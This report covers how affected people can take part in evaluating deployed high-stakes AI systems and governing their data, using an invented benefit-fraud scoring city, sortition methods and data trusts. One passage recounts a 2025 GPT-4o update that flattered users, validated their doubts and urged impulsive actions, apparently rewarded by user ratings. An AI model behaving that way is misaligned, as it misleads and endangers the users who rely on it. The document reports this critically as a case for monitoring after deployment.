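# How affected people can take part in governing the data of high-stakes AI systems and evaluating them after deployment

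## Evaluation after deployment and the place of affected people in it

Public bodies, hospitals and employers use AI systems to score benefit claims for fraud, to decide which patient a nurse sees first and to allocate shifts. These systems are high-stakes because their errors can make a person lose income, health, liberty, work, housing or custody of a child. *Post-deployment evaluation* means measuring how an AI system behaves, and how it affects people, once it is in real use. The evaluator is usually the developer, the *operator* (the organisation that uses the system, which EU law calls the deployer) or an auditor that one of them hires. Participatory approaches give part of the work to *affected people*, those whose lives the system's outputs change. Many of them never use the system, and a benefit claimant may lose a month's money because of a score they never learn about.

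This kind of participation also extends to *data governance*, the rules and decisions about which data a system collects, keeps, labels, shares and learns from, and who makes them. Evaluation depends on those decisions. If a city does not record what language its claimants speak, nobody can easily work out later whether the system makes mistakes more often with speakers of one language than another.

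### Why a system needs testing in use

Developers test AI systems before release, and the tests catch many problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes these tests as valuable but limited, because most run in controlled settings that leave out the conditions of real use.

Part of the trouble is that the data change after deployment. A fraud model learns patterns from past claims, but when rents rise or a large employer closes, different people start to claim and those patterns hold less well. Engineers call this drift. It is hard to detect as it happens because, as Rao and colleagues note, the confirmed outcomes needed to check the scores often arrive late or never. With fraud scores, some outcomes are missing because the operator learns whether a claim was fraudulent only by investigating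 it.

Users also adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs and find uses for it that nobody planned, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Some failures come more from the setting than from the model. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, give the example of software that ranks job applicants. Measuring the ranking model alone would not show that recruiters short of time may default to the names at the top, so that the order of the list decides who gets a proper look.

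The software itself also gets replaced, sometimes every few months. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had done well on stored test questions and that a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. By 27 April early use had made the problem plain, and the next day the company began a full rollback. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. One change was a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings probably rewarded the behaviour that went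 wrong, which is a reason to doubt that user feedback is a cure in itself.

The case was also lucky. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this failure was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect every kind of user and made for funny or alarming posts. A fault that affects a small group and gives them nothing striking to post can last much longer. Benefit claimants are at a disadvantage because they cannot see what the system did with other people's claims.

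### Who does the watching

*Human oversight* is the ability of people to understand, question, correct or stop a system, whether they work for its operator or are affected by the system. In practice the phrase often means only a "human in the loop", a staff member who looks at individual outputs and may override them. EU law provides for this role. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that these reviewers see little of how a system works, which makes it hard for them to decide well.

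Even a caseworker with a perfect view only judges whether a particular score fits a particular claim. That job leaves out questions about the whole system, such as whether the model should use school records, what counts as an error, and whether fraud scoring is worth having at all. Affected people have reason to ask these questions because they bear the consequences of the answers. But a single claimant sees only one letter and one investigation, which is even less than the caseworker sees. Questioning the whole system therefore takes many claimants and a way to combine what they know.

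The usual arrangement is *expert-only monitoring*, in which developers, the operator's staff, regulators or hired auditors choose the questions and judge the results without affected people. NIST's own inquiry shows that this seems natural to the field. More than 250 people took part in its three workshops, and Rao and colleagues describe the 157 who attended the largest as computing providers, operators, outside evaluators and academic researchers. One participant asked how to integrate public input, and the list of open questions included "Who should do monitoring?"

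Vadlamani and colleagues write that internal teams can inspect a model and its training data, and regulators or contracted auditors can see at least part of this, while outside researchers and users can only compare inputs with outputs. But access does not settle what an evaluation should look for. Vadlamani and colleagues also describe the dispute over COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica argued that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides relied on the same data but used different definitions of fairness, and more statistics could not have determined which definition to use.

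Evaluators often choose what to measure based on convenience. Givens told the National Academies workshop that New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When advocates asked why disability was missing, they were told it would be too hard to measure. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University added that community members and frontline workers, even when they take part, rarely have the power to shape what evaluators measure. This doesn't prove that affected people would choose better measures, but it does show that what to measure is a choice, and that making it well takes more than expertise in statistics.

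### An invented city

In an invented example, a city scores 100,000 benefit claimants a year for signs of fraud, and its staff investigate those with high scores. They investigate 2,000 people who have done nothing wrong, or 2% of all claimants. These include 160 of the 4,000 claimants who belong to a language minority, or 4% of that group.

That leaves 1,840 wrongful investigations among the other 96,000 claimants, a rate of about 1.9%. Members of the minority therefore face roughly twice the risk that others do. If the city cut their rate to 1.9%, about 77 of them would still be wrongly investigated each year, some 83 fewer than now. But the citywide rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.9%, and an official who follows that rate would hardly notice the change.

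An analyst could find the gap in an afternoon by breaking down the results by language, if the records include it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face urged this kind of breakdown by subgroup at the National Academies workshop. The example therefore doesn't prove that experts must miss such failures. But someone has to suspect that language matters, and the people most likely to suspect it are the claimants and those who help them with their forms.

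### The evaluation cycle

Dai and colleagues' proposal has three parts: people report their experiences with one particular system, an administrator aggregates the reports over time, and certain patterns in them trigger action. Real organisations divide that action among several people, so it helps to treat investigating, deciding and changing the system as separate steps. ECNL, a European organisation for civil-society law, adds a last step in *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* (2025). It asks organisations to tell participants which of their suggestions led to changes, which did not, and why.

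| Step | Who normally acts | What affected people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | The operator's staff and software, through logs, error counts and complaints | Report harms; propose what the operator should record |
| Aggregation | Analysts at the operator or developer | Help choose which groups to compare; pool reports through an outside body |
| Investigation | Internal teams, hired auditors, regulators | Choose what to test, run tests, judge outputs |
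| Decision | The operator's managers, sometimes a regulator | Advise, vote or veto |
| Change | The developer's engineers and the operator's staff | Agree which data the repair may use; check that it works for them |
| Report back | The operator, if anyone | Receive reasons, answer them, reopen the matter |

In the invented city, a single complaint from a wrongly investigated claimant proves little, since 2,000 people a year could make the same one. Forty complaints that all mention the same language are stronger evidence, provided one administrator receives them all. Dai and colleagues allow this administrator to be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government body or a charity. The choice matters because the city has the records to check a complaint against, but also has some reason to hope it finds no problem. A charity can investigate more freely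 but may not have the records.

Evaluators then have to establish whether the gap is real and what causes it. The cause may be the model, a badly translated form, or staff who interpret the same score differently for different people. Holmes and colleagues warn that evaluators easily credit or blame the model for effects of the workflow around it. Claimants who have been through that workflow can correct these mistakes.

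The cycle can easily stall at the decision. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that the plan for responding to an anomaly found in monitoring was unclear, and one asked who could act on a finding. The city's options include introducing a new form, retraining the model and switching it off. Any change to the software starts the cycle again, because an altered system can fail in new ways, as OpenAI's did. If the city never reports back, the forty people who complained cannot know whether it fixed the problem or refused to, and they have little reason to complain again.

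### Arnstein's ladder

People who can veto a decision have much more power over it than people who can only advise on it. The best-known scale for this difference is much older than AI governance. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had previously advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods.

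The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, where officials hold meetings to win people over or to cure them of their supposed failings. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even sit on a committee while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where the two sides negotiate and neither can change the ground rules alone. With delegated power, citizens hold most of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme.

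New Haven, Connecticut, appears on both the lower and upper parts of the ladder. Officials there called residents to a large meeting about a grant proposal they had not helped draft, and took a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. Residents of the Hill neighbourhood later demanded control and formed a corporation. It received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant to hire its own planners, and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that reviewed its plan.

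An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, applies the distinction to AI. Consultative engagement gathers views to inform someone else's decision, while governance authority is binding power over how a system operates. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when the two sides disagree. The invented city is only consulting claimants if it surveys them about its fraud letters and may ignore their answers. A panel of claimants has governance authority if it can suspend the scoring until the city has dealt with the 4% error rate.

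Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. Neither citizens nor officials are a uniform group, real life might need 150 rungs, and the ladder omits obstacles to reaching the higher ones, including officials' racism and paternalism and the difficulty poor communities have in organising a representative group. She also took seriously the objections that community control costs more, is less efficient and can be exploited by opportunists. For evaluation, a further limitation is that the ladder ranks only power, and a panel with the power to veto a system can still be wrong about why its error rate has doubled.

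### What participation projects have done so far

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed count of where AI projects stand on such a scale. The researchers searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences and selected 80 research papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They coded each paper for why people took part, what was open to discussion, who was involved and what form the participation took. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

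All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only 8 asked them to help set the system's scope and purpose, and 8 let them influence the model itself, for instance its features or the threshold at which a score counts as high. None let them decide against using AI. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once. In 3 of the 80, community members stayed involved throughout the project's life cycle. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," said one interviewee from industry, who thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues are less sure, because token participation can displace genuine participation. But they don't make full ownership by participants the goal of every project.

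The claim that participation mostly ends at launch often appears alongside these figures, but it comes from a different source. The essay on the OECD's site cites the review of 80 papers for the dominance of consultation, but bases its point about launch on the author's fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. There, even highly participatory processes often dissolved once a system went live and control returned to those who had built or commissioned it. The review could hardly have shown this, because Delgado and colleagues selected accounts of design work, which largely excluded the years after launch. The closest they come to a count is the 3 projects in 80.

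Two later papers agree with the fieldwork. According to *Co-Producing AI* (2025), experts keep control of governance after deployment, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) finds that participants rarely gain rights to contest, audit or recommission a running system. Both draw partly on the same earlier literature, so they are weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. The complaint dates back to at least 1969, when consultants quoted by Arnstein reported that Model Cities planners had given "little or no thought" to keeping citizens involved once the plans were carried out.

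*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. They took part in governance in 72 projects, evaluation in 57, deployment in 33, model training in 16 and model development in 9. Participation therefore does extend beyond the design phase, although only 6 of the projects were participatory audits and 3 were cases of shared governance. How common it is remains unknown. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, searched mainly in English and German, and warns against treating the collection as a census. The evaluation category also does not distinguish a workshop held before launch from a panel that meets for years after it, and only 29 of the 131 records give an end date.

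## Who counts as affected and how participants are chosen

If the invented city wants affected people to help evaluate its fraud scoring, it has to decide who counts as affected. It then has to choose a few dozen of them, because 100,000 claimants are too many to meet together.

### Whom the system affects

*Users*, who operate a system or read its outputs, are the easiest people to find. In the city, these are the caseworkers and investigators. They know which scores look odd and how their colleagues treat high ones, but they are not the people whose benefits are suspended. Participatory projects still seem to involve users more often than they involve the people subject to a system's decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how such projects recruit, lists 24 papers that involved users and 14 that involved people subject to the decisions.

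In *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Anna Lenhart uses the term *decision subjects* for the people a system helps make decisions about. All 100,000 claimants qualify, including those who never learn that they have a score and those who committed fraud. Those who committed fraud have an interest in the system missing it, which the city may want to discount, but an unfair investigation can harm them too. The definition leaves out people who were entitled to benefits but never applied because they feared being investigated.

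A fraud model also depends on the people whose data trained it. Some of the city's past claimants have found work or moved away, but their old records still affect how the model scores other people. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) point out in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* that one person's choice to share data can produce inferences that companies use to profile many others. Former claimants therefore have a good case for a say in what the city does with their records, but a weaker case for judging the model's current error rate, since it no longer scores them.

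It is harder to decide whether relatives and neighbours count as affected. A child goes without necessities when a parent's benefit stops, and a sister may lend money for the rent. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) separates primary stakeholders, whom a system affects clearly and directly, from secondary ones, whose ties to it are indirect. Some harm affects a whole district. Kaminski and Malgieri describe a US court that considered how aerial surveillance in Baltimore affected entire Black communities as well as individuals. If the city's investigators keep visiting homes in one neighbourhood, people there may stop claiming money they are owed, and a list of current claimants would not include them.

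The general public has a stake too, since taxpayers pay for fraud and for investigations, and any resident may need benefits one day. But a panel drawn at random from the public would include few people with a score. If the city has a million residents, a panel of 30 would include about three claimants. Such a panel might suit a debate on whether fraud scoring is worth its cost, but it would be a poor way to find out what is wrong with the letters.

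### The all-affected principle

Political philosophers have a general answer to who should take part. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed its awkward results. For example, a friend had suggested, half-seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because the outcome matters so much to them.

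Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that there is a more basic problem with letting only the people a decision actually affects vote on it. Nobody can say who they are until the decision is made, and the decision depends on who votes. Counting everyone whom one of the listed options might affect doesn't solve this, because someone first has to choose the options. For example, if a city asks whether to retrain its fraud model or leave it alone, only claimants seem to have a stake. If someone had proposed scrapping the model and spending the money on buses, bus passengers would have had a stake too. To prevent whoever sets the agenda from choosing the voters, Goodin included everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect, which is roughly the whole world.

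Goodin accepted this result and, as Fung and Gray report, wanted everyone to have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Others think the result refutes the principle. The paper *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that it leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

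Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, replies that the group of people to include becomes unlimited only if every effect counts and entitles someone to a vote. Warren counts only effects on essential interests, meaning a person's chances to develop their abilities and to govern their own life. Food and shelter matter to these interests, but getting into a new film does not. People have a stronger claim to inclusion the more a decision affects them, and they can exert influence through advocacy groups, protest or legal standing as well as votes. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests.

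Warren's reply works well for clear cases, such as a month without benefits, which plainly threatens an essential interest, or a taxpayer's tiny share of the fraud bill, which does not. It works less well for borderline cases, because someone, possibly the city, still has to decide which interests are essential. A rival view, the *all-subjected principle*, avoids that decision by including only those whom a state can compel to obey its decisions, and claimants would qualify. Warren objects that this rule leaves out people who are affected without being compelled. A claimant's sister who lives in another city and pays the rent would be one example.

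A modest version of the principle may be enough for evaluating a system. Fung and Gray describe using it as a tripwire, which gives reason to investigate when a decision harms the important interests of someone who has no influence over it. This doesn't require a complete list of affected people. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, also asks for less than a universal vote. It wants everyone affected by community decisions about AI to inform those decisions.

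### Open invitations, paid respondents and delegates

An open invitation, such as an online form or a public meeting, is the cheapest way for the city to find participants. Dai and colleagues take this approach in their reporting scheme, which is open to "those who interact with" a particular system. Taken literally, that phrase would exclude a claimant who has never used the fraud software. Claimants also can't report a score if they don't know it exists. Open invitations miss people who lack time or don't trust the city, and some groups report harm less often than others. Volunteers can therefore speak with authority about their own experiences but not about how common those experiences are.

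Some researchers are more optimistic about volunteers. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, calls user feedback a potentially "representative" way to monitor AI. But the study also found that existing feedback tools were often hard to find and used unclear terms. People who complete a form that is hard to find will probably be more determined or angrier than most users.

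Dai (2026) is more cautious. *Who is the public?* leaves open whether each common stand-in for "the public" is adequate. The essay recounts a workshop on public feedback for AI that Dai ran at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2026. Dai began with an analysis of posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The posts showed something about ChatGPT's users and their concerns, but Dai concedes that these users are "a very particular choice" of public. Records of real use also don't show why people turned to the system or what happened to them afterwards.

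Researchers can ask about such things if they recruit and pay participants, but the setting is then less natural. According to Dai, a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, usually through the recruitment platform Prolific, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The same sum can be worth a lot in other countries, and the workshop group was unsure how pay at this level affects who takes part. Dai still finds polls useful for coarse judgements. Emma Pierson, one of the speakers, showed results in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were mostly positive about AI while a demographically representative sample of Americans was mostly negative, a difference that a poll of users alone would have missed.

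Paid respondents could tell the city whether its letter is easy to understand. Few of them would be benefit claimants, and fewer still would be claimants in this city, so most could not describe how an investigation affects a household. They also do not represent anyone politically. The claim that their answers resemble those of a wider group is the researcher's, and its reliability depends on the sample.

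Delegates from organisations know far more than individual claimants. An adviser at a legal-aid office may have seen two hundred fraud letters and can spot a pattern that no single claimant could. But relying on delegates leaves out people who belong to no organisation and have never asked one for help. Delegates also differ in their right to speak for others. Members of a claimants' union can elect and replace their delegate. A charity's clients usually cannot, so its delegate has experience of working with claimants but no mandate from them. Kaminski and Malgieri quote a 2024 draft California regulation that blurs this difference by listing "a subset of the consumers" alongside consumer advocacy organisations among the outsiders whom a business may consult about risks.

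As a middle course, Lenhart proposes a programme for decision subjects like the one the US Food and Drug Administration runs for patients. The agency recruits and trains patients to take part in its oversight of medicines, where they help decide matters such as what a clinical trial should measure. Training would help claimants debate with engineers on more equal terms, but after a few years these representatives may know the system too well to see it as a new claimant does.

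### Selection by lot

Random selection, or *sortition*, prevents organisers from choosing individual participants themselves. Its best-known use is the citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen panel of residents who deliberate on a public question. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in practice. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and usually only 2 to 5% accept. The resulting pool of volunteers tends to contain too many people from groups that are more likely to accept, such as graduates. The organisers therefore set quotas, for example that a panel of 40 must include between 19 and 21 women. An algorithm then draws a panel that meets every quota from the pool.

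Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection when some groups are underrepresented in the pool. Suppose the city invites 10,000 random claimants, 400 of whom belong to the language minority. If 1% of the minority and 3% of the others accept, the pool holds 4 minority volunteers and 288 others. The city wants a panel of 30 with exactly one minority member. Each minority volunteer then has a 25% chance of a seat (1 in 4), while each of the others has about a 10% chance (29 in 288).

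Although this looks unfair to the 288, the two groups have similar chances of a seat when counted from the invitation. One seat for 400 invited minority claimants is a chance of 0.25% each, and 29 seats for 9,600 others is 0.30% each. Unequal chances in the pool mostly cancel out the unequal rates of volunteering. However, the correction does not help the minority claimants who declined, and the four who accepted may differ from them.

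When there are several quotas, many panels may satisfy them all, and the method of choosing among those panels also affects each volunteer's chance of getting a seat. Flanigan and colleagues illustrate this with five volunteers for three seats. Two seats must go to young people and one to an old person, and the panel must include at least one man and one woman. Five panels meet these rules. The table gives each volunteer's chance under three methods.

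| Volunteer | Older algorithm | LEXIMIN | All valid panels equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, young woman | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Bob, old man | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Ciara, young woman | 58% | 67% | 60% |
| Dan, young man | 83% | 67% | 80% |
| Ella, old woman | 33% | 50% | 40% |

A lottery without quotas would give everyone a 60% chance of selection. With quotas, Bob and Ella compete for a single seat, so at least one of them must have a chance of 50% or less. The older algorithm, which the UK's Sortition Foundation used, picked people one at a time and was designed only to avoid breaking a quota later. It gave Ella a 33% chance, although 50% was possible.

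LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues introduced, makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest lottery among them. It then adds another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer and recalculates, repeating this until no further panel would help. Finally, it draws a panel at random using the calculated probabilities.

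Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The people with the lowest chances under the older algorithm tended to have many traits that were over-represented in the pool.

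Organisers can also let volunteers check their chance of being selected. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, and the organisers drew a three-digit number live to pick one. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that their chance was 4.7%.

LEXIMIN also has a weakness: it draws from only a few panels, which can tie some volunteers' chances closely together (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026). *Maximally Random Sortition*, the paper that points this out, proposes a method that makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the last column of the table. The effect is the same as drawing 30 names at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, but the algorithm avoids the near-endless wait. The method worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and gave more varied combinations of traits than LEXIMIN-style methods,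 but individual chances were less equal, and Ella's would be 40%.

No selection algorithm can fix every problem with the volunteer pool. A sceptical blog post, *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), observes that volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" make up for it. Quotas balance only the traits the organisers list, so if people who fear the city refuse its invitation, a panel with the right ages and incomes will still be too trusting of it. Volunteers may also misstate a trait to improve their odds, a risk that *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) tries to limit through algorithm design. A panel chosen by lot may resemble claimants in the listed traits, but claimants didn't choose it and can't vote it out.

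### How many seats for a small minority

A group that makes up 4% of claimants would have an average of 1.2 seats on a representative panel of 30. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that a single random draw can stray far from this average. If the city could draw 30 people directly from all its claimants, the chance of selecting no one from the group would be 0.96^30, or about 29%. A quota of one seat removes that risk, but it leaves one person to speak for 4,000 others, probably in a language that isn't their own.

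People who have experienced the harm are even rarer. The city wrongly investigates 2% of claimants a year, so a random panel of 30 has a 55% chance of including nobody who was wrongly investigated in the past year. Only about one in twenty such panels would include a minority claimant with that experience. A representative panel can therefore know very little about the fault it is supposed to find.

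One remedy is to over-represent the minority on purpose. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, written for companies new to public engagement, recommends looking for atypical users instead of the average one, and warns that members of a community often disagree. If a panel had five minority members, they could disagree among themselves, and the other panellists would be less likely to mistake one person's view for the group's. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) describes a related machine-learning method called *jury learning*, which lets content moderators choose explicitly whose judgements a model should learn from when it is trained to recognise toxic comments.

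The objection is that five seats out of 30 are about four times the group's share, and the extra seats could decide a close vote. Allocating seats in proportion to harm would justify only some of the increase, because minority claimants suffer 160 of the 2,000 wrongful investigations, or 8%, which would entitle them to 2.4 seats. The case for five is stronger when the panel's task is to look for faults, because the city can check a suspected fault against its records and a false alarm does little harm. If the panel can suspend the system, the city could keep the five seats and weight the votes, so that each minority member counts for 0.24 of a vote and each of the other 25 for about 1.15. People who had come to be heard might find that hard to accept.

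The city also cannot fill five seats with four volunteers. If 1% of invitees accept, it would have to invite 2,000 of its 4,000 minority claimants to expect 20 volunteers, and it would need to know who they are. If it has never recorded claimants' language, it will have to ask community organisations to pass the invitation on.

### Pay, language, disability and time

It may be better to find out why so few people from the minority accepted. Their acceptance rate in the example was a third of everyone else's, which a letter written only in the city's main language could explain. If a translated letter and the promise of an interpreter raised the rate to 3%, the same 400 invitations would produce 12 volunteers instead of 4. Each would then have about an 8% chance of getting the one reserved seat, close to the 10% chance that other volunteers have of being selected, so there would be much less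 imbalance for the quota to correct.

Paying benefit claimants is trickier than paying most people, because extra income can reduce their benefits. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) reports on a Dutch project about AI in healthcare that held eight sessions with 13 women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers. The Netherlands limits how much residents can earn before they lose some of their benefits, so the lead researcher made sure that the study's payments did not affect participants' benefits. If the invented city pays each panel member 600 euros for six days of meetings and its benefits office deducts the full amount, a claimant has in effect worked six days unpaid, and may also have to explain the income to the fraud investigators.

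Not paying participants has a drawback too, since it favours people who can afford to give up their time. The Partnership on AI warns that participants may feel exploited if their ideas improve a product and they gain nothing from it, or feel they wasted their time if nobody uses what they said.

The Dutch project also treated meeting times and places, food, care and adjustments for individual needs as conditions of taking part. It met in a community centre in the participants' neighbourhood and provided meals. For the city's panel, a weekday meeting at the town hall would exclude many claimants with jobs or small children. Someone with a chronic illness may manage two hours by video but not a full day, and a deaf claimant needs an interpreter booked in advance. The organisers have to settle these arrangements before they send the invitations, because people who expect to be unable to attend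 will not enter the pool.

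## Shared control over the data of a deployed system

Even a well-chosen panel can examine only what the records contain. The city and its software supplier keep making decisions about those records long after launch, and these decisions affect which faults an evaluation can find.

### Data decisions after launch

The city has to decide which logs to keep. To compare error rates, an analyst needs every claimant's score, including the scores of the many claimants nobody investigated. To find out whether an update caused a fault, the analyst also needs to know which version of the model produced each score and what information it used at the time. If the city deletes scores after three months, a claimant who wins an appeal in the sixth month can't find out what went wrong. But a permanent file of suspicion scores on 100,000 people is also a danger to them, and some may prefer deletion.

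How the city records personal traits matters, as well as whether it records them. Suppose its only record of minority status is whether a claimant asked for an interpreter. Of the 4,000 minority claimants, 1,000 did. The interpreters helped them with the form, so the city wrongly investigates only 20 of them, or 2%. The other 140 wrongful investigations fall on the 3,000 who struggled with the form alone, but the records count these people with the majority. An analyst comparing the two recorded groups would see a rate of 2% in each and find no gap.

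Outcome labels, the results staff enter when they close an investigation, can also hide the gap. Suppose 80 of the 160 wrongly investigated minority claimants had ticked the wrong box on a badly translated form, and investigators recorded this as "fraud". The group's recorded rate of wrongful investigation would halve to 2%. A successful appeal should correct the label, but only if someone links the appeals office's files to the model's.

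The city also decides who may inspect this data. If its contract with the supplier treats the scores as a trade secret, a legal-aid adviser who suspects a pattern in them can't check for it. People without access sometimes gather their own data, as drivers and volunteers have done for audits, but they could hardly reconstruct 100,000 scores.

Wrong labels do more damage when the supplier retrains the model, because the new version learns to treat people who fill in the form this way as fraudsters. Only investigated claims get a label, so the model also learns little about claimants it has always scored low. The city could fill this gap by investigating a few hundred claimants at random. But most of them would be innocent, and claimants are better placed than the supplier to judge whether the extra data would justify the intrusion. CSIRO's *Monitor and evaluate during deployment*, guidance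 from Australia's national science agency, recommends that new or emerging groups of stakeholders take part in monitoring and retraining.

### Trusts, cooperatives, committees and commons

Several kinds of institution can give affected people a say in such decisions. Janssen, Cloete and Singh describe data trusts, data commons and similar bodies as *data intermediaries*, which act between the people the data is about and the outsiders who want to use it. The table shows four arrangements in their usual form, though real institutions often combine them.

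| Arrangement | Who holds the rights | Who decides | What happens to a request for data | How a person withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, for the benefit of others | The trustees | Trustees check it against the trust's purpose | As the trust's terms allow |
| Data cooperative | Each member, over their own data | Members, through votes and elected boards | A board reviews it, then each person agrees or refuses | Removes their own data |
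| Access committee with lay members | The organisation that holds the data | That organisation, on the committee's advice | Staff check it, then the committee recommends | Uses whatever opt-out the organisation offers |
| Community-held commons | The community together | The community or a body that answers to it | The community applies its own rules or licence | May remove a personal contribution, but not shared knowledge |

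In a data trust, people authorise someone else to make decisions about data for them. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation, uses the term only when the trustees have a fiduciary duty, the highest obligation that one party can owe another in law, which includes undivided loyalty. Working examples are hard to find. In the best-documented attempt, the institute tested the idea by helping to set up a Data Trust Advisory Board at INSIGHT, a hub that gives researchers anonymised eye scans from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and from University Hospitals Birmingham. But the hospitals remained legally accountable for the data, and the institute thought it wrong to take that accountability away from their staff or to place a fiduciary duty on the board's members. The members agreed to a memorandum of understanding instead, and the institute concluded that this was not a data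 trust, despite the board's name.

INSIGHT does have a working access committee, a board that began with ten members, including patients with sight-threatening conditions and people with experience of health research and regulation. According to HDR UK, the national body that funds INSIGHT, the hub's chief data officer reviews each application before passing it to the board. The board then recommends granting it, granting it with conditions, deferring it or refusing it. INSIGHT doesn't have to follow this advice, but the board's terms of reference provide for detailed minutes, and for an explanation when INSIGHT disregards the advice. The Open Data Institute added these rules because, when it looked at similar committees, it couldn't always find out who sat on them or why they had been overruled.

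The hub has since grown. Moorfields Eye Hospital describes it as the world's largest collection of its kind, with millions of retinal images, and reports that the board meets regularly to scrutinise every application. A further grant will pay for a new phase, according to the hospital's *New initiative to transform UK eye health research by linking national data*. The number of requests the board has refused or changed would be a better measure of its influence than the size of the collection.

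Members of a data cooperative own the institution that holds their data. MIDATA, a non-profit cooperative in Switzerland, stores health data in encrypted accounts. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, an elected ethics board reviews researchers' requests, and account holders decide case by case whether to share any data and can withdraw it at any time. To vote, account holders must join the cooperative, which MIDATA's *Become a member* says is open to residents of Switzerland. Each member has one vote in electing the directors and changing the cooperative's rules. MIDATA doesn't pay people for data because, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, money might attract people without the disease in question or tempt patients to report too often or incorrectly.

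MIDATA was still active in 2026, when it announced a medical award for an app called SERO. Its home page has no membership figure. The figure matters because if few account holders become members, a small group makes the rules for everyone else's data.

A data commons keeps authority with the community, whereas a data trust hands it to trustees. Marine Collins Ragnet draws this contrast in the essay on the OECD's site. She traces the commons model to Elinor Ostrom, the economist who won a Nobel prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski (2022), in *Data Commons Primer*, name three pillars of a data commons: rules about access, collective governance, and value for the public.

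Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, comes close to this model. Its archive holds around 1,000 hours of Māori speech from more than 30 years, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, and the people who contributed the recordings still own them. A "kaitiakitanga licence", from the Māori word for guardianship, prohibits uses such as discrimination and surveillance. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence also covers every partnership with an outside agency. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku is now using seven years of government funding to build a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can make their own language tools.

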